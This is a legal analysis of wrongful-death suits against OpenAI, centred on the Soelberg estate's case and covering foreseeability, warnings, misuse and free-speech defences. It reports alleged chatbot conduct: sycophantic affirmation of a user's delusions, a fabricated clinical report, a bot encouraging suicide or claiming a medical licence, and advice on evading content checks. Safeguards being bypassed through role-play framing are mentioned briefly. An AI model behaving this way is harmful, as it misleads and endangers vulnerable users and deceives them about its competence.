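The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who are suing OpenAI over his death, accuse the company of deliberately loosening its rules on self-harm. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse discussions of self-harm with one to keep the conversation going. It also alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations."

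Those changes would matter less to Soelberg's estate, because he did not discuss suicide in his public chats. A change in how the model handled false beliefs would matter far more. The plaintiff in another suit, *Doe v. OpenAI*, alleges that OpenAI "removed safeguards requiring the system to reject false premises", according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). If OpenAI's internal documents confirm that, Soelberg's estate could trace the first defect on its list to a specific decision.

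The case against Sam Altman is weaker, at least from what is public. Under California law, an executive is liable for a company's negligence only if he took part in the wrongful act, directed it or authorised it. In its summary of the suit, Hagens Berman accuses OpenAI, its subsidiaries and its executives together of having "knowingly bypassed safety parameters", but doesn't say what Altman himself did.

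Other plaintiffs have been more specific about Altman's role. The Raine complaint alleges that he knowingly brought the launch forward while bypassing safety protocols, and the Adams complaint alleges that he "personally overrode safety objections". The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names him as a defendant. None of this is evidence in the Lyons case. The estate will need a witness or a document that connects Altman to a decision affecting the model Soelberg used.

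### What OpenAI knew before the deaths

Foreseeability matters to the jury as well as the judge, because a company can be careless only about risks that it knew of or should have known of. By 5 August 2025, a good deal of information was public:

- **8 August 2024.** In its safety report on GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that some early testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, and that users might come to rely on it emotionally.
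- **October and December 2024.** Families sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters. One mother blamed a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide. Another family's complaint concerned a chatbot that had appeared to condone killing parents who limit screen time.
- **12 February 2025.** OpenAI's published rules for its models told them not to flatter users or agree with them all the time.
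- **21 March 2025.** OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released research that included a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. Those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to report more loneliness and emotional dependence.
- **2 May 2025.** In its account of the withdrawn update, OpenAI said that sycophancy could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It added that memory sometimes made the effects worse.
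- **13 June 2025.** The New York Times described several people who had become delusional while using ChatGPT. Police had shot one of them dead, a man with diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might reinforce harmful behaviour.
- **4 August 2025.** OpenAI said that GPT-4o had, in rare instances, failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

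The last statement came a day before police found the bodies, too late for OpenAI to have done much. But the company must have learned of those instances earlier, and the estate will want to know when. The June article is probably the most useful item. After it appeared, OpenAI could not plausibly claim that nobody had warned it ChatGPT might feed a psychotic person's delusions, with fatal results. Soelberg lived for more than seven weeks after that.

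The record is weaker on the risk that a delusional user would kill himself, as Soelberg did. OpenAI's public statements before the deaths did not mention that risk. They dealt mainly with dependence and flattery, and only the 4 August statement mentioned delusion. In negligence law, a defendant generally need not foresee the exact course of events, only the general kind of harm, and suicide is a well-known risk of psychosis. But Seeborg has indicated that the risk of self-harm and the risk to others may need separate proof.

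Nothing public suggests that anyone warned OpenAI about Soelberg himself. In the *Doe* case, the plaintiff says she gave the company the name of a user who was harassing her, described the clinical-style reports he was generating about her, and asked it to intervene. Foreseeability is much simpler to argue there. Soelberg's estate has to rely on what OpenAI knew about its users in general, unless it can show from the company's records that an automated system flagged his conversations. That is worth checking, because the Raines allege that OpenAI's systems tracked their son's decline.

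Private complaints from other users could also fill the gap. In the amended complaint published by Tech Justice Law Project (2025), Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old Canadian, says he had no sign of mental illness until May 2025 and then had a crisis that ChatGPT induced. He sued only after Soelberg's death. It would help the estate to prove that users like him had written to OpenAI before August and that someone there had read the messages.

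OpenAI's estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania dates from October 2025, so it cannot establish what the company knew in July, but it does show that OpenAI could measure the problem. If OpenAI could have measured it a year earlier, the estate can argue that a careful company would have. Plaintiffs usually prove constructive knowledge this way.

### The two failure-to-warn claims

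The California Supreme Court distinguished strict liability for failure to warn from negligent failure to warn in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case. Under strict liability, a manufacturer must warn of a risk that was known, or that it could have known from the best scientific and medical knowledge available at the time, even if a reasonable company would have thought the risk too small to mention. To prove negligence, the plaintiff must show that the company's silence fell below the standard of care, which depends on how a reasonable company would have judged the risk.

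If, in early 2025, OpenAI had read a few reports of chatbots worsening delusions and decided after honest thought that a warning would alarm millions of people to protect very few, that decision might defeat the negligence claim. But if the risk was already scientifically knowable, the decision would not defeat the strict liability claim.

Whether the risk was generally recognised, as *Anderson* requires, is open to argument. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis, but this was only a hypothesis. The estate's position was much stronger by June 2025, though most of the evidence still came from individual cases rather than controlled studies. A judge who wanted firm medical consensus might find that there was none before Soelberg's death.

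A line beneath the chat box told users that ChatGPT could make mistakes and that they should check important information. That warned them about wrong answers, but it would not lead anyone to expect that a chatbot might agree with a false belief for months and make it harder to give up. According to Hagens Berman, the estate complains that OpenAI failed to warn consumers about "misleading or false information", and OpenAI will say that the line gave that warning. The estate would do better to concentrate on sycophancy and delusion, which the line does not mention.

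A warning's wording is only part of the problem, because Soelberg had come to trust the chatbot more than the people around him. By July 2025 he might have seen an on-screen notice from OpenAI as part of the conspiracy he believed in. He could also have asked ChatGPT what the notice meant, and a sycophantic model might have told him that it applied to other people.

A warning would have had a better chance of working earlier. In late 2024 Soelberg was still comparing several chatbots, and he later wrote that he had resisted some of ChatGPT's flattery. When he first signed up or turned on memory, OpenAI could have told him plainly that ChatGPT tends to agree with its users and may strengthen false beliefs. That could have given him a reason to keep resisting. OpenAI could also have told him that a new chat may draw on old ones. It had the information for such a notice by 2 May 2025 at the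 latest.

ChatGPT was the only source Soelberg still trusted. He asked it for a clinical evaluation at a moment of doubt, when it could have replied that it could not assess him and that it often agreed with people who were unwell. A warning given in such a reply is hard to distinguish from a safer design, so the failure-to-warn and design claims largely overlap.

His mother might also have acted on a public warning. She lived with him, and newspaper and television coverage of a known danger could have helped her understand what his long hours at the screen might mean. But she already knew he was ill and wanted him to move out, so it is unclear what more she would have done.

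The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, make a more direct argument in their own suit against OpenAI. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they allege that adequate warnings would have made him sceptical and prompted him to seek help in the real world. That may be more plausible for someone who had become dependent on a chatbot than for Soelberg, who thought his persecutors were watching him.

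### The Unfair Competition Law claim

The estate's accusation of unlicensed psychology, which Daily Journal quotes from the complaint, would fall under the UCL's ban on unlawful practices. The underlying law would be California's licensing statute for psychologists. It covers anyone who calls themselves a psychologist or does a psychologist's work, which includes assessing and diagnosing patients and using psychological methods to change how they feel or behave.

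If the estate can show that ChatGPT did a psychologist's work, it doesn't have to show that ChatGPT claimed to be one. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* identifies the difficulty with that approach: "when does a conversation become the practice of medicine?" The question is especially hard in mental health, where talking is a treatment and one exchange can combine emotional support, diagnosis and therapy. On the broadest reading, the rule would require a licence for the emotional support that friends give each other.

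The fake medical report with Soelberg's "Delusion Risk Score" is a stronger example of professional practice than most. If a person had produced it for a paying client, a licensing board would probably have looked into it. ChatGPT's usual replies, in which it agreed with him or called him gifted, look much less like professional practice. OpenAI can also argue that the legislature wrote the statute for people in professional relationships. In 2025, California passed a separate law against AI systems that imply they hold a healthcare licence, which took effect after Soelberg's death. OpenAI could cite that law as a sign that the older rules did not cover chatbots.

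Other plaintiffs and officials have adopted the same theory. The Shamblin family's UCL claim, which McGuireWoods calls unconventional, rests on ChatGPT's use of "clinical empathy" and open-ended questions. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege the chatbot practised medicine when it drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure drug. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*, a psychiatry and law journal article that mentions the Soelberg deaths, says negligent treatment by a chatbot could be grounds for suing its maker.

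The clearest cases involve chatbots that falsely claim to have qualifications. Tech Brew's *A chatbot posed as a doctor* describes a suit by Pennsylvania over a Character.AI chatbot that told a state investigator it had a medical degree and a Pennsylvania licence. It also reports that in December 2025 (four months after the deaths), 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, to say that giving mental health advice without a licence is illegal.

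In an earlier complaint, sent on 10 June 2025, consumer and technology groups asked attorneys general, licensing boards and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate platforms with character chatbots. The complaint, Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), was not aimed at OpenAI, but it shows that the legal theory was in circulation while Soelberg was still using ChatGPT.

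The estate can also rely on the other two parts of the UCL, which cover fraudulent and unfair practices. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and an invented medical report might qualify. The test for an unfair practice is looser, and California courts have not agreed on one version of it for consumer cases. Under any part of the statute, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, and a death does not count as such a loss. If Soelberg paid for a ChatGPT subscription, the fee would be the most obvious loss to claim, but the estate would have to show that he paid it because of the conduct it complains about.

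## OpenAI's case that users answer for their own acts

No public report describes a filing in which OpenAI responds to the merits of the estate's seven claims. Its only known argument in the Lyons case was that the court should dismiss or pause the suit in favour of the Adams case, and it lost that argument in April 2026. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, a running list of coverage, and the timeline on Hagens Berman's case page both end with that ruling. A defendant normally has 14 days to answer the complaint after a federal judge refuses to dismiss a suit, so OpenAI has probably either filed an answer that reporters overlooked or obtained more time.

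OpenAI's public comments on the deaths add little to this argument. When the Adams case began in December 2025, a spokesperson called it "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and promised to review the filings, as Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (2025). The company also listed safety improvements, such as sending sensitive conversations to safer models. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to "reserve judgment" on such cases, saying that the first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. Its one known factual claim about Soelberg's chats, made to The Wall Street Journal, is that ChatGPT had encouraged him to contact outside professionals.

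OpenAI has argued more fully in other lawsuits. It will probably reuse some of those arguments against the estate, although the facts differ.

### Misuse and the terms of use in the Raine case

The best guide to this argument is OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, filed in a San Francisco state court on 25 November 2025. The parents allege that ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old son in planning his suicide. OpenAI denied that the chatbot caused his death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company's lawyers wrote that Adam had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. They added that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had said the people he turned to ignored him.

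As a fallback, the lawyers argued that if anything about ChatGPT did contribute to the death, the cause was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by Futurism. Such lists are common in answers to lawsuits, because a defendant who leaves out a defence may lose the right to raise it later. The word "unforeseeable" matters most because of California's law on misuse.

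OpenAI cited its own rules to argue that Adam's use was unauthorised. PC Gamer reported that the company's usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide* adds that OpenAI cited its ban on under-18s using the service without a parent's consent, and accused Adam of getting round warnings by claiming he was "building a character". OpenAI also cited a clause telling users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

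Little of this applies easily to Soelberg. He was 56, so parental consent is irrelevant. His public chats don't show him asking for help with suicide or disguising a request to get past a safeguard. He told ChatGPT what he believed and asked what it thought. The most useful of OpenAI's terms would be the rule against treating the chatbot's replies as a substitute for professional advice, because Soelberg did ask for a clinical evaluation. But ChatGPT gave him one, in the form of a medical report. It would be odd for OpenAI to blame him for believing a document that its product had made to look professional.

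OpenAI's terms of use would not settle the case even if Soelberg had broken them. Since *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), California courts have not let manufacturers use contract terms to escape strict liability for injuries to consumers. Courts are more likely to enforce a clause limiting liability for ordinary negligence, but they generally refuse to enforce one against claims of gross negligence or fraud. The terms would be more useful to OpenAI as evidence that it had told Soelberg not to trust ChatGPT too much.

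### When misuse defeats a product claim

Under California law, a manufacturer must design its product for the ways people will actually use it, including some wrong ones. People stand on dining chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective. In *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson* (1972), a bread delivery driver was hurt when a collision broke a metal catch and sent the trays behind him flying forward. The California Supreme Court held that vehicle makers must allow for crashes because they are foreseeable, even though they are not an intended use.

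Under the state's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if the manufacturer proves that the misuse was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should count as the only cause of the harm. Lesser misuse may still reduce the damages under comparative fault rules.

The estate can argue that Soelberg did not misuse ChatGPT. Hagens Berman notes that OpenAI markets the chatbot for general consumer use, and long personal conversations are well within that use. The estate's lawyers write in the complaint that ChatGPT took his instability and "reflected that instability back at him, but with greater authority". If so, the danger arose while the product was operating normally.

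Foreseeability is also a difficult point for OpenAI. When a company bans a particular use, it has plainly foreseen that some customers will try it. Its policy on self-harm is therefore good evidence that Adam broke a rule but poor evidence that nobody could have expected him to. The same goes for getting round safeguards. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and their complaints point out that some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. If that is true, OpenAI should have expected people to circumvent them. (Soelberg may never have needed to.)

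The defence also does not match the facts, because Soelberg's killing of his mother and himself was not a use of ChatGPT, proper or improper. To rely on those acts, OpenAI would have to argue that they broke the chain of causation, which is a separate defence with its own test.

Misuse could become a more important defense if the full chat log shows that Soelberg steered the chatbot, for example by telling it to play an ally who never doubted him. OpenAI could then argue that he caused it to echo his beliefs. A court would probably still find such use foreseeable, since people often give chatbots roles to play, but a jury might hold him partly responsible. The estate's lawyers have helped OpenAI somewhat on this point by writing that ChatGPT expanded a delusional world that Soelberg "was more than ready to believe".

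### The shooting cases and the duty to warn

In the Florida State University case, OpenAI denies that it could have foreseen the attack or had a duty to warn. It has apparently also raised a free speech defence, since Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a victim's widow disputing it.

OpenAI can less easily plead ignorance in the cases over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June after she repeatedly described gun violence. Some employees discussed calling the police, but the company decided against it, and she opened a second account. The province, one of the plaintiffs, alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation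 to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss these suits, arguing in part that they belong in Canada. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that British Columbia's interest in the tragedy far outweighs California's "generalized interest" in regulating companies based there. In the Soelberg estate's case, by contrast, OpenAI has so far asked a federal court in California to leave the matter to a state court in the same city.

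OpenAI's argument about duty matters more for Soelberg's estate. The court released a less redacted version of the motion on 7 December 2026. As the Chinese technology site IT Home describes in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), OpenAI argues that no law required it to report Van Rootselaar's chats to the police, and that a chatbot developer does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn. Sam Altman had earlier apologised in a local newspaper for not reporting the account, but regretting that decision does not mean the company had a legal duty to report, and OpenAI's lawyers will insist on that distinction.

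The therapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. Nobody warned her, and two months later he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable steps to protect the likely victim. The legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has made a serious threat of violence against an identifiable person.

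On the public evidence, OpenAI would win this point against Soelberg's estate even if a court treated ChatGPT as a therapist. Soelberg voiced suspicions about his mother, Suzanne Adams, but the chats he posted contain no threat against her. The *Tarasoff* duty also exists to protect the person the patient endangers. Here that would have been Adams, whose estate has its own lawsuit.

The phrase "duty to warn" covers two obligations here. The shooting victims say OpenAI should have warned the police about a dangerous user, while Soelberg's estate says it should have warned a user about a dangerous product. Every manufacturer has some duty to warn users about its product's dangers, even without a special relationship. A ruling for OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge cases would therefore not defeat most of the estate's case. The main exception is the alleged defect that ChatGPT did not end conversations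 that put identified people at risk, because that claim depends on OpenAI recognizing a threat to someone else.

### How far the argument goes

OpenAI can build a serious defence from these points. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, and the company meets none of them. A psychiatrist who suspects psychosis can examine the patient, read the medical history and talk to relatives, but ChatGPT has only what the user types. Many of Soelberg's messages, such as the one about God's glory, are things that healthy religious people also say. His friends and the Greenwich police had known for years that he was in trouble and did not prevent the deaths, so a jury might reasonably wonder why a software company should have done better.

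OpenAI's position is also stronger when the proposed remedy is to report people, because attacks are so rare that a monitoring system would probably flag far more harmless users than dangerous ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in a million of 900 million users is about to attack someone in a given week, and that the system catches nine in ten of them while wrongly flagging one harmless user in a thousand. It would flag about 810 dangerous people and about 900,000 harmless ones. Staff would have to read a huge number of private conversations to tell them apart. People who feared a visit from the police might stop confiding in anyone, and such visits can end in a police shooting, like the one described in The New York Times's June 2025 article.

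OpenAI's argument is strong against a duty to call the police, however, but fairly weak against a duty to stop agreeing with a user. Most of its reasoning concerns what OpenAI should do about a user, while the estate mainly objects to how ChatGPT treated Soelberg. OpenAI did not need to diagnose him to stop ChatGPT from telling him he was sane. A false alarm would also matter much less if it only led to a more sceptical reply. A harmless user who asks whether his printer is spying on him loses very little when ChatGPT suggests ordinary explanations first.

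OpenAI's own monitoring weakens its privacy argument. The company found and banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, when Soelberg was still talking to ChatGPT, so it was already examining some private conversations for signs of danger. OpenAI can correctly answer that repeated descriptions of gun violence are much easier to detect than paranoia that develops slowly, but it would then be defending the limits of its monitoring and could no longer object to monitoring in principle.

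In February 2026 OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom the company may notify if the user seems to need support. The feature requires the user's consent and does not involve the police. It might not have helped Soelberg, who suspected his mother and had ended at least one old friendship over his beliefs.

### Refusals, referrals and the chat log

OpenAI counts more than 1,800 refusals in Van Rootselaar's chats and more than 500 suggestions that she seek professional help. By contrast, the bank suing for Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT never pointed Soelberg towards psychiatric or psychological help and never refused to "engage in delusional content", Collins and colleagues report.

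Both accounts could be accurate. A chatbot refuses when someone asks for something its developer has forbidden, such as help with violence. Soelberg asked ChatGPT about things like a printer he thought was a surveillance device, and no rule against violent content would have stopped it from answering. The plaintiffs blame an autumn 2025 update for making violent material easier to obtain, so Van Rootselaar's chats were also partly with a later version of ChatGPT than Soelberg used. OpenAI's high counts may reflect changes it made after Soelberg died.

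The counts are hard to interpret without the total number of messages, and they do not rule out harmful replies elsewhere in the log. According to IT之家, *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to avoid OpenAI's content checks and make a 3D-printed gun. A judge would want to know what the chatbot said at the critical moments, and the same will be true in Soelberg's case.

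Soelberg's estate has reason to be careful with the word "never", which comes from the Adams complaint. The public chats already include a suggestion to contact emergency services. If OpenAI can find even a few chats in which ChatGPT suggested that he see a psychiatrist, they would disprove a claim worded that way. The passages that Hagens Berman quotes from the estate's own complaint make a narrower accusation, that ChatGPT declared him sane when he asked for an evaluation and did not urge him to get professional care. A handful of referrals in other chats would not refute that accusation.

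In its Tumbler Ridge motion, OpenAI says that after several safety-focused replies in a row, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked the new ChatGPT and would switch to other AI tools. It says her use then fell by more than 90%. Soelberg's estate could cite this as evidence that firmer replies can reduce a troubled user's reliance on a chatbot. OpenAI could reply that Soelberg, who had compared several chatbots in 2024, would have found one that agreed with him.

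OpenAI has also accused plaintiffs of quoting chats selectively, both in the Tumbler Ridge motion and in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), which said the Raines' excerpts needed more context. That criticism would be fair in Soelberg's case, because he chose which chats to post. But OpenAI holds the complete log, and according to the Adams complaint it declined to give the mother's estate the full history.

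In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI tried to keep the quoted chats out of public view, citing privacy, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a federal law restricting when companies may disclose users' messages. Judge Jacqueline Corley allowed most of them to become public. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT or that the company was unable to consent to disclosure itself. Privacy would be an even weaker reason to withhold Soelberg's log from Lyons, who as administrator can ordinarily consent on his behalf.

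### AB 316 and the defence that the AI acted alone

AB 316, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to suits alleging that an AI system caused harm. A defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

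AB 316 would stop OpenAI from defending the "Delusion Risk Score" by arguing that the model generated it without an employee's instruction. OpenAI could still argue that nobody could have predicted such a reply, though a jury may find the two arguments much the same. It could also still blame Soelberg, because AB 316 would leave intact the core of its defence in the Raine case, which blamed the user rather than the model.

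It is uncertain whether AB 316 applies to the Lyons case. The estate sued on 29 December 2025, before the law took effect on 1 January 2026, but the filing date is probably not decisive. California statutes normally apply only to the future unless the legislature provides otherwise. In *Elsner v. Uveges* (2004), the state's Supreme Court explained that new rules about how to conduct a trial can govern later trials over older events, but a new rule that changes the legal consequences of past conduct cannot. The estate can argue that AB 316 only limits what a defendant may plead, and that OpenAI had pleaded nothing when the law took effect. OpenAI can answer that removing a defence changes the legal consequences of what it did in 2025.

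The estate's simpler response is that the defence never existed. Courts cannot hold a computer program liable, and they have long held manufacturers responsible for products that malfunction without anyone's instruction. On that view, AB 316 only confirmed the existing rule, so its start date makes little difference. If the judge decides that Connecticut law governs the product claims, the estate will need the older rule anyway, because AB 316 is a California statute and probably would not apply.

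## Whether a chatbot's replies are a product or protected speech

Regardless of what Soelberg did, OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the chatbot's replies as speech, or that Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields it from suits over online content. The product argument would mainly affect the strict liability claims, which apply only to products. The other two arguments could defeat all seven claims.

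The two negligence claims could survive a finding that ChatGPT is a service, but they allege negligent design and negligent failure to warn, which some courts also treat as product claims. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), a California judge dismissed a negligent design claim after finding Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If Judge Seeborg took the same view of ChatGPT, the estate might need his permission to add a claim for ordinary negligence.

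### What counts as a product

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often consult, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, also count as products if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Software may or may not meet this definition.

Courts have been more reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopaedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It contrasted the book with aviation charts, which it likened to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. OpenAI could compare the fake medical report Soelberg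 received to the encyclopaedia, since he too trusted false written information. The estate could answer that a program that assesses a user on request is more like a compass than a book.

If Connecticut law governs, OpenAI would have another useful precedent in *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002). A mother claimed that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son. A federal judge in Connecticut held that the game was not a product for the purpose of her claim, because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas.

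The estate's best argument rests on the purpose of strict liability. As SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court developed the rule because buyers could no longer judge factory-made goods for themselves, while manufacturers could anticipate dangers and spread the cost of injuries. That reasoning fits ChatGPT well, because Soelberg had no way to inspect GPT-4o and OpenAI could test it before release.

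OpenAI can reply that ChatGPT writes something different for every user, which is typical of a service. SCOCAblog rejects a similar argument about social media because the underlying system is the same for everyone, just as a hammer is a product whatever its owner builds. That reasoning fits a feature like endless scrolling well, but it is less convincing for a chatbot because the estate says the individually written replies harmed Soelberg.

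### How California courts have treated apps

California judges disagree about whether apps are products, and the state's Supreme Court has not settled the question. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, one of many suits by young people who say social media harmed them, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles court threw out the product claims. She reasoned that a platform is intangible and that people use it in too many different ways for the usual design tests to work. She thought negligence was "better suited" to new technology and let that claim proceed. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. The verdict shows that a plaintiff can win a claim about an app's design without calling the app a product.

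Families in *Neville v. Snap* blamed Snapchat's design for the deaths of children who bought fentanyl through the app. The judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and refused to dismiss the product claims at the outset.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who sits in the federal district where the Lyons case is pending, took a third approach in her *Order granting and denying in part* (2023). She considered each challenged feature separately and declined to classify whole platforms. She compared features such as parental controls with physical goods and allowed claims over them to continue. This approach suits the estate, which has listed separate defects. But she applied New York and Georgia law to the product claims, so her order is only indirect evidence of what California law requires.

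None of these rulings binds Seeborg. If California law governs, he has to predict what the state's Supreme Court would decide. The estate can cite *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), in which a California appeals court based strict liability on the policies behind it rather than on technical labels. But that case was about an exploding laptop battery, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* points out that Amazon's liability came from its role in distributing physical goods.

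OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings in the California state cases, National Law Review reports. But the plaintiff in the Florida State University case argues that OpenAI has itself described ChatGPT as a product, according to Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026).

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The leading ruling on a chatbot comes from a Florida lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. He was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the exchanges were romantic or sexual. Garcia alleges that he became addicted within months, withdrew to his bedroom and quit the basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In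 February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and asked one of the characters what it would think if he could "come home right now". The chatbot answered "please do my sweet king", and he killed himself moments later.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*). On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the others continue.

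Conway treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia objected to what the characters had said about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

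That reasoning helps Soelberg's estate, but OpenAI can argue that it is too broad. Everything a chatbot writes depends on its design, so a plaintiff could recast any complaint about its words as a complaint about its design. A judge who wanted to keep the two separate would have to ask whether the estate can describe a defect without relying on the opinion ChatGPT expressed.

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of its young male customers. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. The company compared the output to video games and social media, which have First Amendment protection, but didn't explain why "words strung together by an LLM" deserved it too.

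Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies choose which posts to show. Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves such decisions to an AI system. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that Character.AI's output was speech at that stage, but she did not rule that it wasn't. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by Garcia's lawyers, called the decision "truly historic", though the decision mostly postponed the free speech question.

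The question was never answered in that case. Conway refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, and on 7 January 2026 the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms. No appeals court reviewed her reasoning, and no jury decided whether the app was defective. Defence lawyers Ulmer, Phillips and Walton warn in *USA Trends and Developments* (2026) that companies in such cases may face broad demands for internal documents and pressure to settle even if they would eventually win on the law.

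Seeborg is free to disagree with Conway because one federal trial judge's ruling does not bind another, and Conway was applying Florida law to the product claims. Seeborg has to follow the US Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit on the First Amendment. Conway also had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway could not consider evidence of what Google had done to fix the problems its employees reported.

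### Whether the First Amendment protects the replies

The First Amendment limits civil lawsuits as well as censorship laws, because a court that awards damages for speech uses government power to punish it. FIRE, a free speech organisation, objected to Conway's ruling. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that if AI output has no protection, the government would have "almost limitless power" over what information chatbots may provide, and private plaintiffs could sue to force developers to remove views the plaintiffs dislike. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), a commentary from a conservative think tank, also says the ruling "misses the mark".

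Their concern is serious. If a state banned chatbots from criticising its governor, most people would consider it censorship, even though no human had written the criticism. Readers have a right to receive ideas, and it is hard to see why they should lose that right when software writes the words.

Plaintiffs answer that speech needs a human with something to express. Garcia's lawyers described Character.AI as a parrot that predicts responses without understanding them, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died by suicide after using Google's Gemini chatbot, likewise argues in its suit that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026).

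Soelberg's estate does not need to prove that ChatGPT's replies aren't speech, because people can be liable for some harmful speech. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station for the driver's death. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents blamed Ozzy Osbourne's songs for their 19-year-old son's suicide, but a California appeals court held that the First Amendment barred the suit.

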